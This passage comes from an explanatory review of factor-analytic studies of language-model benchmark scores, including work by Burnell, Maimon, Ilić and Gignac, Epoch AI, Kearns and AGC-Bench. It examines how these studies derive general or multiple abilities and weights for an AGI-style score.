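| InstructGPT curie | −0.19 | −0.99 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| InstructGPT davinci-003 | 1.21 | 0.47 | 3.58 | 1.96 | 2.36 |

At the three smaller sizes, the instruction-tuned model in each pair has the higher total only when language modelling is excluded. A user who wanted answers to questions would presumably prefer the tuned model, so weights based on explained variance would rank each of these pairs in the wrong order for that user.

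The pairs also complicate the finding about opposite effects, because none shows a clear gain in reasoning alongside a loss in language modelling. Reasoning scores barely differ within the three smaller pairs and jump only in the largest, where language modelling scores also rise slightly. The two correlations therefore come mostly from different models. OpenAI may also have changed more than the tuning between versions, so the differences within pairs cannot be attributed to tuning alone.

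### Eight factors in 60 models

*IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger matrix of 60 models and 44 tasks. The revised version, *From Benchmarks to Skills*, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in July 2026. The models were all instruction-tuned and came from 24 families. They included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, but those with published sizes had only 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers ran every task with three prompts and averaged the results. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, marked the free-form answers.

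They applied varimax rotation to their eight factors. They required the eight together to explain 85% of the variance, but don't report each factor's share. The eight factors explain at least 62% of the variance for every task.

To name each factor, the researchers picked the tasks with the largest positive and negative loadings on it. They gave language models short descriptions of these tasks, asked for a skill label and edited the suggestions. Different wordings of the request led to the same interpretations, so the procedure is repeatable, which is an improvement on one person's judgement. However, a language model can find a plausible label for almost any list of tasks.

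The table lists the eight factors and the tasks that load most strongly on each. The last column lists the tasks that Burnell and colleagues also used, with the factor each belonged to in their 2023 study. Each shared task appears in the row for the factor on which it has its highest listed loading in the newer study.

| Factor (2025) | Highest loadings | Shared tasks and their 2023 factor |
|---|---|---|
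| General language understanding | QQP 0.86, MRPC 0.85 (both recognising paraphrases) | HellaSwag, IMDB (comprehension) |
| Fine-grained entailment and bias | QNLI 0.92, RTE 0.89 (both judging whether one text supports another) | BBQ, MMLU (reasoning); BLiMP (language modelling) |
| Long-document comprehension | CoQA 0.88 (conversational questions about documents), XSum 0.86 (news summaries) | XSum, CNN/DailyMail, QuAC (comprehension) |
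| Truthful instruction following | None above 0.33 | TruthfulQA (reasoning) |
| Specialised-knowledge questions | BoolQ 0.84 (yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages), MedQA 0.80 (medical exams) | BoolQ, OpenBookQA (comprehension); GSM8K (reasoning) |
| Social and ethical judgement | CivilComments 0.38 (toxic comments), MMLU 0.33 (exams in 57 subjects) | CivilComments (reasoning) |
| Faithful summarising and quantitative precision | SQuALity 0.78 (summaries of long documents), MATH 0.49 | MATH (reasoning) |
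| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA 0.68 (graduate science), TriviaQA 0.42 (trivia) | LegalSupport (reasoning) |

Some of these names fit their factors poorly. The strongest task on the "specialised knowledge" factor asks yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and trivia is among the strongest on "graduate-level reasoning". The factor for truthful instruction following has the weakest support. A loading of 0.33 means that the factor explains about 11% of a task's variance. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.2 standard deviations above average on this factor, so one model out of 60 accounts for almost half of the factor's variance.

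Because Maimon and colleagues average the factors, truthful instruction following and social judgement together make up a quarter of the total. If the factors were instead weighted by explained variance, calculated from only the loadings in the paper's summary table, general language understanding would get about 30% of the weight and truthful instruction following about 1%. Including the many smaller loadings would narrow that gap, but probably not close it.

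The researchers also checked how stable the factors were. Removing 30% of the models at random rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees, and removing any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean an unrelated factor. These are good results, but they show only that the factors survive small changes to one collection of models and tasks. When the team fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and applied them to 12 newer ones, the error in reconstructing scores rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42.

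Maimon and colleagues propose three uses for their factors, none of which is a verdict on AGI:

- **Finding redundant benchmarks.** HellaSwag and two tests of sentiment in film reviews add little that other tasks don't already measure, while TruthfulQA and GPQA add more.
- **Profiling a new model cheaply.** An evaluator runs the model on 12 well-chosen tasks and estimates its eight factor scores from those.
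- **Choosing a model for a new task.** An evaluator tries 12 varied models on the task, estimates which factors it depends on and predicts how the remaining models would do.

Burnell and colleagues had a similar aim. They hoped that a few tasks for each factor could replace dozens of benchmarks.

Maimon and colleagues think a single average hides too much, but they compared the average of their eight factors with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Across the 13 models with both, the factor average correlated with the ratings at 0.73, while a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86. The researchers argue that voters reward fluent and confident answers and undervalue precision and deep reasoning, so a closer match to the ratings isn't necessarily a better measure. They may be right, but then the Arena comparison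 gives no reason to prefer the factor average to the plain average.

### Which factors recur

No factor from the first study reappears intact in the second. The comprehension factor comes closest, but its tasks split into three groups in the second study: general language understanding, long documents and specialised knowledge. Maimon and colleagues describe this as refining a broad ability into narrower ones, which fits the data reasonably well. Most of these tasks still involve reading a text and answering questions about it or summarising it.

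The reasoning tasks no longer group together. Those shared by both analyses are spread across six of the eight factors, and even the two mathematics benchmarks load most heavily on different ones. GSM8K loads at 0.46 on specialised knowledge and 0.39 on quantitative precision, while MATH loads at 0.49 on quantitative precision. In the 2023 data, the two benchmarks correlated at 0.96. This change would be expected if the earlier factor had depended on two exceptional models, although differences in prompts and marking could also have contributed.

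The language modelling factor disappears for a simpler reason. Maimon and colleagues included no direct tests of next-token prediction, so the only trace of the old factor is the grammar test, BLiMP, which is grouped with entailment and bias. An ability that makes up 21% of the total under one set of machine-derived weights is absent from the other because of which tests the researchers chose.

In the 2023 study, larger models scored higher on all three factors, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.70. In the later study, only truthful instruction following was clearly related to size. Much of this change is probably because the later study's models were closer in size, so size could explain less of the difference in their scores.

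Agreement on the number of factors would not mean much by itself. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that Ruan and colleagues also settled on three dimensions in 2024, but those were principal components, and the first explained about 80% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and, using parallel analysis, retained only one factor.

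*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) also reports three factors, but from models' answers to individual questions. GSM8K questions dominate the first, which the paper labels quantitative reasoning. HellaSwag and WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to) dominate the second, labeled procedural commonsense. TruthfulQA dominates the third, labeled misconception resistance. TruthfulQA and GSM8K therefore fall under separate factors here, although in the 2023 data they correlated at 0.92 and shared one. These factors follow the boundaries between benchmarks so closely that they might partly reflect each benchmark's format.

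All three analyses share one distinction, with GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and HellaSwag (everyday continuations) loading mainly on different factors. This modestly supports separating mathematical problem-solving from everyday language understanding in a machine-derived score, but it isn't evidence of how much each should count. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues already separates mathematics from reading and writing.

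## Studies that found one dominant dimension

Ilić and Gignac analysed a battery that also included GSM8K and HellaSwag, but they found that a single factor accounted for most of the differences between models. They had expected more structure, and planned to test whether four Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) abilities, with a general factor above them, appear in language models as they do in people.

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. Many entries were near-copies, because developers often take an existing model, train it slightly further and upload it under a new name. They used a clustering program to cut the list to 2,680. Another 264 models disappeared from the site within three months and one was a duplicate entry, which left 2,415. For the main analysis, they counted models with similar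 names and the same number of parameters as one model, which left 591. Names are a crude guide to how much two models differ, but the results were very similar with all 2,415 models and with a subset of 1,599.

They assigned three tests to each ability. Nine of the twelve came from a single benchmark, MMLU.

| CHC ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | HellaSwag; GSM8K; elementary mathematics (MMLU) |
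| Quantitative knowledge | Statistics, algebra and econometrics; elementary mathematics; elementary and high-school mathematics (all MMLU) |
| Reading and writing | European history; US history (both MMLU); WinoGrande |
| Domain knowledge | Law, ethics and philosophy; health; miscellaneous (all MMLU) |

All the correlations between tests were positive. They averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.99.

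### The four-ability model failed

The planned second-order model gave no interpretable solution. For two of the four abilities, the software estimated a negative variance for the part that the general factor doesn't explain, and a variance cannot be negative.

This may be because the human categories did not group tests by how strongly they correlated. HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid reasoning tests, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which was supposed to measure reading. The three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were nearly interchangeable, and they correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 with the two history tests.

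Ilić and Gignac ran a parallel analysis, which supported one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. A two-factor model also fitted poorly, and its factors correlated at 0.78. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor for all twelve tests and one group factor for the knowledge and reading tests. The model also allowed for correlation that these factors did not explain within three pairs of tests: HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the two history tests, and two of the mathematics tests. It had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089.

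The model mostly fits well, but this is weaker evidence than the same fit would have been for the originally planned model, because the researchers adjusted the model to the same data they tested it on. The general factor doesn't depend much on those adjustments, since every test correlates positively with every other.

The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in test scores. Loadings on it averaged 0.81, and the highest was 0.96, for the test of statistics, algebra and econometrics. Loadings on the group factor averaged 0.50. Merging knowledge with reading has some justification, because the two are also hard to separate in people. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two correlated at 0.91.

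They did not compute weights for an overall score, but their correlation table is enough to do so. The first principal component gives 28% to the domain knowledge tests, 27% to reading and writing, 23% to fluid reasoning and 22% to quantitative knowledge. These weights are all within 3 percentage points of equal weighting (25% each), even though the four categories did not fit the data.

### Why the factor is stronger than in people

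Both the average correlation between tests and the general factor's share of the variance are higher here than in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons:

- **Steadier performance.** People get tired, anxious or distracted, while a language model processes every question in the same way.
- **Longer tests.** The median test had 300 questions, more than most people could answer without losing concentration. Longer tests contain less random error, and random error lowers correlations.
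- **Similar tests.** None of the twelve measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

The first two reasons both concern reliability, the share of the variance in a test's scores that isn't random error. Reliability was typically 0.97 for the language model tests, against perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for human intelligence tests in practice. The standard correction divides the average correlation by the reliability, which raises the human average from just under 0.5 to roughly 0.6 and the language model average from 0.73 to 0.75. Measurement error could therefore explain about half of the gap between the two averages.

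Ilić and Gignac accept that the narrow range of tests probably inflated the general factor somewhat. They point out that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler intelligence scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. But nine of their tests came from one benchmark, and some took different questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, so this battery may be narrower than the Wechsler verbal subtests. Two of the three fluid reasoning tests were really mathematics tests, which made a separate reasoning factor hard to find. For these reasons they call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence, which they would expect to cover spatial tests too.

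### One factor in newer models and harder tests

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used harder and more varied benchmarks, including programming, tool use and long documents. It took scores for 156 models from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. A single factor explained 75% of the variance.

The table gives each benchmark's loading and two sets of weights calculated from the loadings. The first set is proportional to the loadings, and the second uses the regression method.

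| Benchmark | Loading | Weight from loading | Weight from regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.943 | 10.9% | 20.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.926 | 10.7% | 15.7% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.922 | 10.7% | 14.8% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 0.875 | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.870 | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 0.861 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
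| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.834 | 9.7% | 6.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 0.825 | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | 0.818 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.768 | 8.9% | 4.5% |

Weights proportional to the loadings are almost equal, but the regression method gives half of the total weight to three benchmarks and less than 5% to Humanity's Last Exam, even though many people would consider it the most demanding test of knowledge on the list.

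The paper's main contribution is NeuroCognition, a set of three tests adapted from neuropsychology. In Raven's matrices, a model picks the item that completes a pattern. In a spatial working memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the wrong ones. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, it must detect when a hidden sorting rule changes. The researchers ran the tests on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

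The average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks (the ten above and a test with images). But the image version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% of the image matrices, Gemini 3 Pro 40% and GPT-5 28%, while people average 81%. The general factor may therefore not capture the ability to solve visual patterns.

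The evidence for this is weak. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The researchers compared the tests with a benchmark average but did not include the tests in the factor analysis, so it is unknown whether they would have formed a second factor.

### Epoch's index and "Claudiness"

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. The index does not use factor analysis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, places models and benchmarks on a common scale using a method similar to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In its usual form, the expected score is:

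expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method estimates all three from the available scores, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks without hand-chosen weights. It assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's capability.

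Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* checked that assumption with a principal component analysis of the scores behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its twelve largest weights were all positive and fairly even:

| Benchmark | Weight | Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.30 | WeirdML | 0.26 |
| Aider polyglot | 0.29 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 0.25 |
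| OTIS Mock AIME | 0.28 | CadEval | 0.24 |
| LiveBench | 0.27 | SWE-bench Verified | 0.23 |
| SimpleBench | 0.27 | GSO-Bench | 0.22 |
| Balrog | 0.27 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 0.19 |

Five of these twelve benchmarks (Aider polyglot, WeirdML, CadEval, SWE-bench Verified and GSO-Bench) mainly require a model to write code. Together they have 40% of the weight in the table, while the three mathematics benchmarks have 23%. As with HELM's language modelling tasks, the weight largely reflects how many such tests there are, so weighting benchmarks evenly gives more weight to the abilities that more of them test.

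The second component was borderline in the parallel analysis. Its largest weights were:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company (simulated office work) | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse (using a computer) | 0.37 |
| VideoMME (understanding video) | −0.35 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment (a factory-building game) | 0.33 |
| VPCT (visual physics) | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | −0.26 |

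The article's author first interpreted the component as skill at computer tasks combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. A colleague summarized it as "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. The author named the component "Claudiness" and takes it as slight evidence that developers have to work on different abilities separately.

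A component like this is hard to use in an AGI score, because either a positive or a negative weight would penalise useful skills, whether mathematics and vision or office work. If the analyst leaves it out, the score omits the only pattern besides general capability that might be more than noise.

Missing scores make the result less certain. Epoch AI kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and used the best score where a model had several reasoning settings. It filled in each missing score with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. Filled-in scores follow the pattern of the known ones, so this step probably makes benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

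### Comparing factor models on single questions

The analyses described so far use one score per benchmark. Hardy and colleagues used the answers to individual questions, which shows whether questions from the same benchmark measure the same thing. Their data came from a Hugging Face leaderboard with six benchmarks, about 20,700 questions and roughly 4,240 models submitted by March 2025.

Fitting a factor model to every question at once was infeasible, so the researchers drew 400 random samples of questions and fitted six structures to each. The table shows median results. Prediction accuracy is the chance that the factor model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, among answers not used to fit the model. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

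| Structure | CFI | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Second-order: general factor above six benchmark factors | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor: general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.86 | 0.58 |

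The last structure has the best CFI but predicts little better than guessing, which is typical of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor model because it did well on both measures. The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks rather than prediction, where six unrelated factors did almost as well. No structure fully explained how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related.

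In the bifactor model, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85. The specific factors for IFEval (following instructions) and MATH had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, and the other four specific factors were below 0.30. A score for what MMLU-Pro or GPQA measures beyond general ability would therefore be mostly noise in these data, and a poor basis for a separate category.

The general factor was also the one most closely tied to model size. Larger models scored consistently higher on it, while size made little difference to most of the specific factors, with MMLU-Pro the main exception. Instruction-tuned models scored much higher on the IFEval factor. Ilić and Gignac similarly found that the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with their general factor and at only 0.11 with the knowledge and reading factor.

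Replacing the leaderboard's average with the general factor changed the ranking most at the top. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. The weights don't explain all of these changes, because Hardy and colleagues also adjusted their general scores for each model's size, tuning and submitter.

### Why some studies report one ability and others several

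Several other analyses from 2026 found a dominant dimension. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component explained 90% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) tested 65 models on 163 tasks, and one factor explained almost 70%. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested only creativity, in six domains, and one factor explained 81.5%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) studied economic benchmarks, and the first component explained 79.4%.

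The table compares the main studies, including the two that found several factors. The last column shows the variance explained by the largest factor or component.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors kept | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Exploratory factor analysis, oblique rotation | 3 | 33% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Principal axis factoring, varimax rotation | 8 | Not reported |
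| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Confirmatory bifactor model | 1 general, 1 group | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Principal axis factoring | 1 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components | 1, second borderline | About 50% |
| Hardy and colleagues | About 4,240 | 6 benchmarks, by question | Confirmatory bifactor model | 1 general, 6 specific | Not reported |
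| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 tasks | Factor analysis | Up to 3 | Almost 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 1 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creativity domains | One-factor extraction | 1 | 81.5% |

The shares in the last column aren't directly comparable because they depend on both rotation and the method used. The 33% for Burnell and colleagues is a share after rotation. For Ilić and Gignac's correlation table, the first principal component explains about 76% of the variance, ten percentage points more than the general factor in their bifactor model.

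Part of the real difference between the studies comes from the batteries. If a battery has p tests with an average correlation of r, the first principal component must explain at least r + (1 − r)/p of the variance. This minimum is 75% for Ilić and Gignac, whose tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and 58% for Burnell and colleagues, whose tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. Burnell and colleagues' earlier battery was more varied, partly because it included next-token prediction. Even 58% is a larger share than Epoch AI found.

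The rules for deciding how many factors to keep also differ. In Ilić and Gignac's table, the first two eigenvalues are about 9.1 and 1.04, so keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above one would give two. Parallel analysis keeps only the first, because 1.04 is below the second eigenvalue typical of random tables of that shape, which is a little under 1.2. The rejected component contrasts mathematics with HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a distinction that recurred in the studies that found several factors.

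Parallel analysis can hardly find a second factor when one factor dominates a small battery. In *AGC-Bench*, the six eigenvalues add up to 6 and the first is 4.89, which leaves 1.11 for the other five. A second factor would have needed an eigenvalue of about 1.2 to be retained, which is more than the other five combined. Larger batteries leave more room for additional factors. Parallel analysis kept up to three factors in Krumdick and colleagues' data, which covered 163 tasks, even though the first factor was nearly as dominant as in the smaller studies.

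An analyst can also summarise correlated factors with a general one. For the three factors Burnell and colleagues found, a rough estimate is that comprehension would load on a second-order general factor at 1.00, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.43. The same data can therefore support either three abilities or one general ability, but the general ability would be almost identical to comprehension, so a factor that is general in the statistical sense can still mostly reflect one kind of task.

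## How the choice of models and benchmarks changes the factors

The factors and weights depend on which models and benchmarks an analyst includes. Some choices make little difference, but others can split a dominant factor into two or reduce a benchmark's weight by more than half.

### Model size

Larger language models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark, so a factor analysis that ignores size may end up measuring it. Ryan Kearns argues this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggesting that Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor and Ilić and Gignac's general factor are both proxies for parameter count.

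Kearns used scores from the second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard for 4,395 openly available models, which had from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores were for 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which earlier language models did worse than the average human rater. The tasks include counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Model size alone explained 52% of the variance in scores on a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on one about working out who is telling the truth.

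Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, adds a second equation to the ordinary factor model:

- Scores: x = Λf + ε
- Abilities: f = w log(n) + u

The first line is the same factor model as before. In the second line, n is the number of parameters, w sets how strongly each ability rises with size, and u is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also corrected the scores for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%, essentially by replacing each score with log[(score − c)/(1 − score)], where c is the score expected from random guessing.

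The raw scores yield a single dominant factor, but the structured model yields two large ones, which account for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory and that including size revealed this.

However, that comparison both corrects the scores and adds information about size. Correcting the scores alone split the dominant factor into almost the same shares. The factors in the structured model also remain closely related to size, which explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in the three largest factors.

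The fit measures don't settle the matter either. With corrected scores, adding size made the fit slightly worse on both common measures, lowering the CFI from 0.984 to 0.978 and raising the RMSEA from 0.062 to 0.068. Kearns puts more weight on the Akaike information criterion, which is lower when a model makes the data more likely and higher for each extra quantity the model estimates. It fell from 222,038 to 218,743. This large improvement mainly shows that size helps to predict abilities, which nobody disputes. A general ability that grows with size would produce the same improvement.

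A more direct test is to predict every score from parameter count and analyse what is left over, which Kearns did as a preliminary step. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the total variance to 49%. So parameter count accounts for perhaps a quarter of the average correlation in these data, and a dominant dimension remains after removing its effect. That dimension could still reflect scale in a broader sense, because models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how much training data they had.

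The split has a limited effect on weights based on explained variance. The third factor in the structured model covers much the same tasks as the second factor in the ordinary one, mostly those that require keeping track of several steps. Their shares are 14% and 16%, respectively. The remaining tasks get most of the weight in both models, but the structured model divides it between one factor for counting, simple parsing and detecting sentiment and another for logic, sarcasm and everyday judgements about causes.

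Kearns also tested how well the structured model predicts scores on a held-out task, comparing it with a method based on model size alone and one based on principal components, which Ruan and colleagues had used to forecast the scores of stronger models from those of weaker ones. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, fitted the relation between those abilities and the held-out task on the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The table shows the average squared error on the corrected scores, first for all tasks and then without a puzzle about sequences of events, the task on which every method did worst.

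| Method | All 19 tasks | Without temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from the one difficult task. The structured model also had the advantage of corrected scores, while the principal components came from raw ones, so even a clear win would not have shown that the size term caused it.

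Both methods predict much better than parameter count alone. Some advantage is expected, because they use five dimensions rather than one. But in the example that Kearns describes in detail, the first principal component provided most of the predictive power. If that component were only a stand-in for parameter count, parameter count itself should have predicted about as well.

### Models that share an ancestor

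Many leaderboard entries are base models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, that other developers have fine-tuned, or trained a little further. Hundreds of models can descend from one base and inherit most of its strengths and weaknesses. The 4,576 models on the leaderboard that Kearns used had only 64 distinct architectures.

Shared ancestry can create correlations by itself. Suppose half the models in a table descend from a weak base and half from a strong one. Within each half, scores on two tests are unrelated, but the averages of the two halves differ by two standard deviations on both tests. Across the whole table, the two tests then correlate at 0.5. An analyst would find a common factor, but it would reflect only the difference between the two bases.

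Related models also make a sample look larger than it is. Factor analysis usually treats each model as independent evidence, but a hundred versions of one Llama model mostly repeat the same evidence about Llama. A formula from survey statistics shows the size of the effect. If N models fall into families of m, and the scores of two models from the same family correlate at ρ, the sample is equivalent to about N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent models for estimating an average score. If ρ is 0.8, a sample of 4,000 models in 40 families of 100 is equivalent to only about 50 independent models.

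The formula is less accurate for correlations than for averages, but counting related models as independent could still seriously distort the number of factors. In random data with 19 tests, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.13 if there are 4,000 independent models and about 2.4 if there are 50. Parallel analysis that counts every fine-tuned copy as a separate model will therefore set its threshold too low and keep factors it should reject.

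Models also cluster by who uploaded them. When Hardy and colleagues divided up the variance in leaderboard scores, differences between benchmarks accounted for 43 to 46% of it, the person or organisation that uploaded a model for 8 to 9%, and the model's architecture for 4 to 6%. Leaving out whole families, or everything from one uploader, is therefore a better test of how stable a set of weights is than leaving out models at random. Dropping random models leaves most families in place, so the weights will look more stable than they are.

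One remedy is to remove near-identical models, which had little effect on the general factor when Ilić and Gignac did it. Another is to compare only models that share a base model. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, by Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), does this with a dataset of more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks from the same leaderboard. They wanted to know which abilities affect which others, so they had to account for the base model, because a strong one could raise two abilities at once without either affecting the other.

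Their method depends on two assumptions:

- Among models fine-tuned from the same base, abilities affect one another in a fixed order and in a linear way, though the strength of each effect can differ between bases.
- Every benchmark score is a weighted sum of the abilities, and the weights are the same for all bases.

Jin and colleagues grouped models by the base model they descend from and separated each group's scores into statistically independent sources of variation. They then searched for one set of abilities that could produce those sources in every group. Three abilities described the scores well for models descended from four bases, two Llama and two Qwen. The first, general reasoning, relates most closely to BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. It affects instruction following (IFEval), which in turn affects advanced mathematics (the hardest questions in MATH).

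The researchers also tested the second step experimentally. They fine-tuned three models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and scores on the hardest mathematics questions rose. This is better evidence of a causal effect than any correlation, but the effect may not be on mathematical ability. A model can lose marks for presenting a correct answer in the wrong form, and Jin and colleagues suggest that some reported gains in mathematics after fine-tuning come from following instructions better. If so, a score that weights the two benchmarks separately partly counts instruction following twice.

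When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models to the original four, the second and third abilities stayed the same, but the first changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. An analyst could reasonably give general reasoning a large positive weight, but neither direction of the trade-off is obviously better.

Whether to hold the base model constant depends on the purpose of the weights. Jin and colleagues found that training the base model largely determines general reasoning, so comparing models with the same base removes much of the variation in general reasoning. That is sensible for studying fine-tuning, but an AGI score also has to compare systems from different developers, where the differences between base models matter most. The analyst may then have only a few dozen separate cases, one for each base model, even if the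 leaderboard lists thousands of models.

### Repeated tests

Near-copies of a test distort the weights in a similar way. Suppose a battery has four tests, each of a different ability, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Each ability gets 25% of the weight under any of the usual methods. Someone then adds a second version of the first test, which correlates at 0.95 with the original and at 0.5 with the other three. The table shows how much weight the first ability gets afterwards.

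| Method | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per category | 25% | 25% |
| Equal per test | 25% | 40% |
| First principal component | 25% | 44% |
| Factor score (regression method) | 25% | About 74% |

The abilities of the models are the same throughout. Counting tests equally gives the repeated ability two fifths of the weight. Principal component analysis gives it slightly more, because the two versions share so much variance that the component moves towards them. The regression method gives it much more, as it did with the two knowledge tests in the three-test battery. Only the method that fixes categories in advance is unaffected, and it requires someone to recognise that the two tests belong together.

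An analyst would notice two benchmarks that correlate at 0.95. Partial overlap is harder to deal with, as when several coding benchmarks differ in language and format but require many of the same skills. One solution is to average related benchmarks before the analysis, so that each group enters as a single column. This stops a skill from gaining influence on the factors just because several benchmarks test it, but it can make a general factor look much stronger.

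*AGC-Bench* tested only creativity. It covers 83 models from 2024 to 2026 and 67 datasets, with tasks that include writing stories, inventing metaphors and suggesting directions for research. It averaged the datasets into six domains before the factor analysis, so each domain represents about 11 datasets. A single factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The domains' loadings on this factor were between 0.87 and 0.94, which would give them almost equal weights.

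Averages of several tests correlate more strongly than the tests themselves, because the peculiarities of single tests partly cancel out. The six domains in *AGC-Bench* correlate with one another at about 0.78 on average. If every pair of datasets correlated at only 0.25, averages of 11 datasets would still correlate at about 0.79. In that case, the first component would explain roughly 80% of the variance across the six domains but only 26% across the 67 separate datasets. The true correlations between datasets will vary and may be higher than 0.25, but the first component can explain a large share of the variance among averages even when the individual tests are only weakly correlated.

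The study also gave five creative tasks to people and models, and kept 201 people and 80 models after excluding invalid responses. A standard measure of how consistently individuals score across tasks was 0.64 for the models and 0.42 for the people, which implies average correlations between tasks of about 0.26 and 0.13. These correlations are much lower than the 0.78 between domains, although they are not directly comparable with it because the tasks and scoring method were different. Since both groups did the same tasks, the results also suggest that creativity is more general in models than in people.

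The creativity factor is stable in other respects. It explained 81.4% of the variance when the researchers left out stories, the largest domain, and its eigenvalue barely changed when they drew random sets of 60 models. Controlling for performance on letter puzzles, their test of reasoning, lowered its share of the variance only to 76.8%.

None of this shows that a factor from a narrow battery is a separate ability. Models' overall creativity scores correlate at 0.77 with a general intelligence index from Artificial Analysis and at 0.76 with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. If a battery mixed creative tasks with science and programming, much of the creativity factor might merge into a broader one, but an analyst couldn't tell how much from scores on creative tasks alone.

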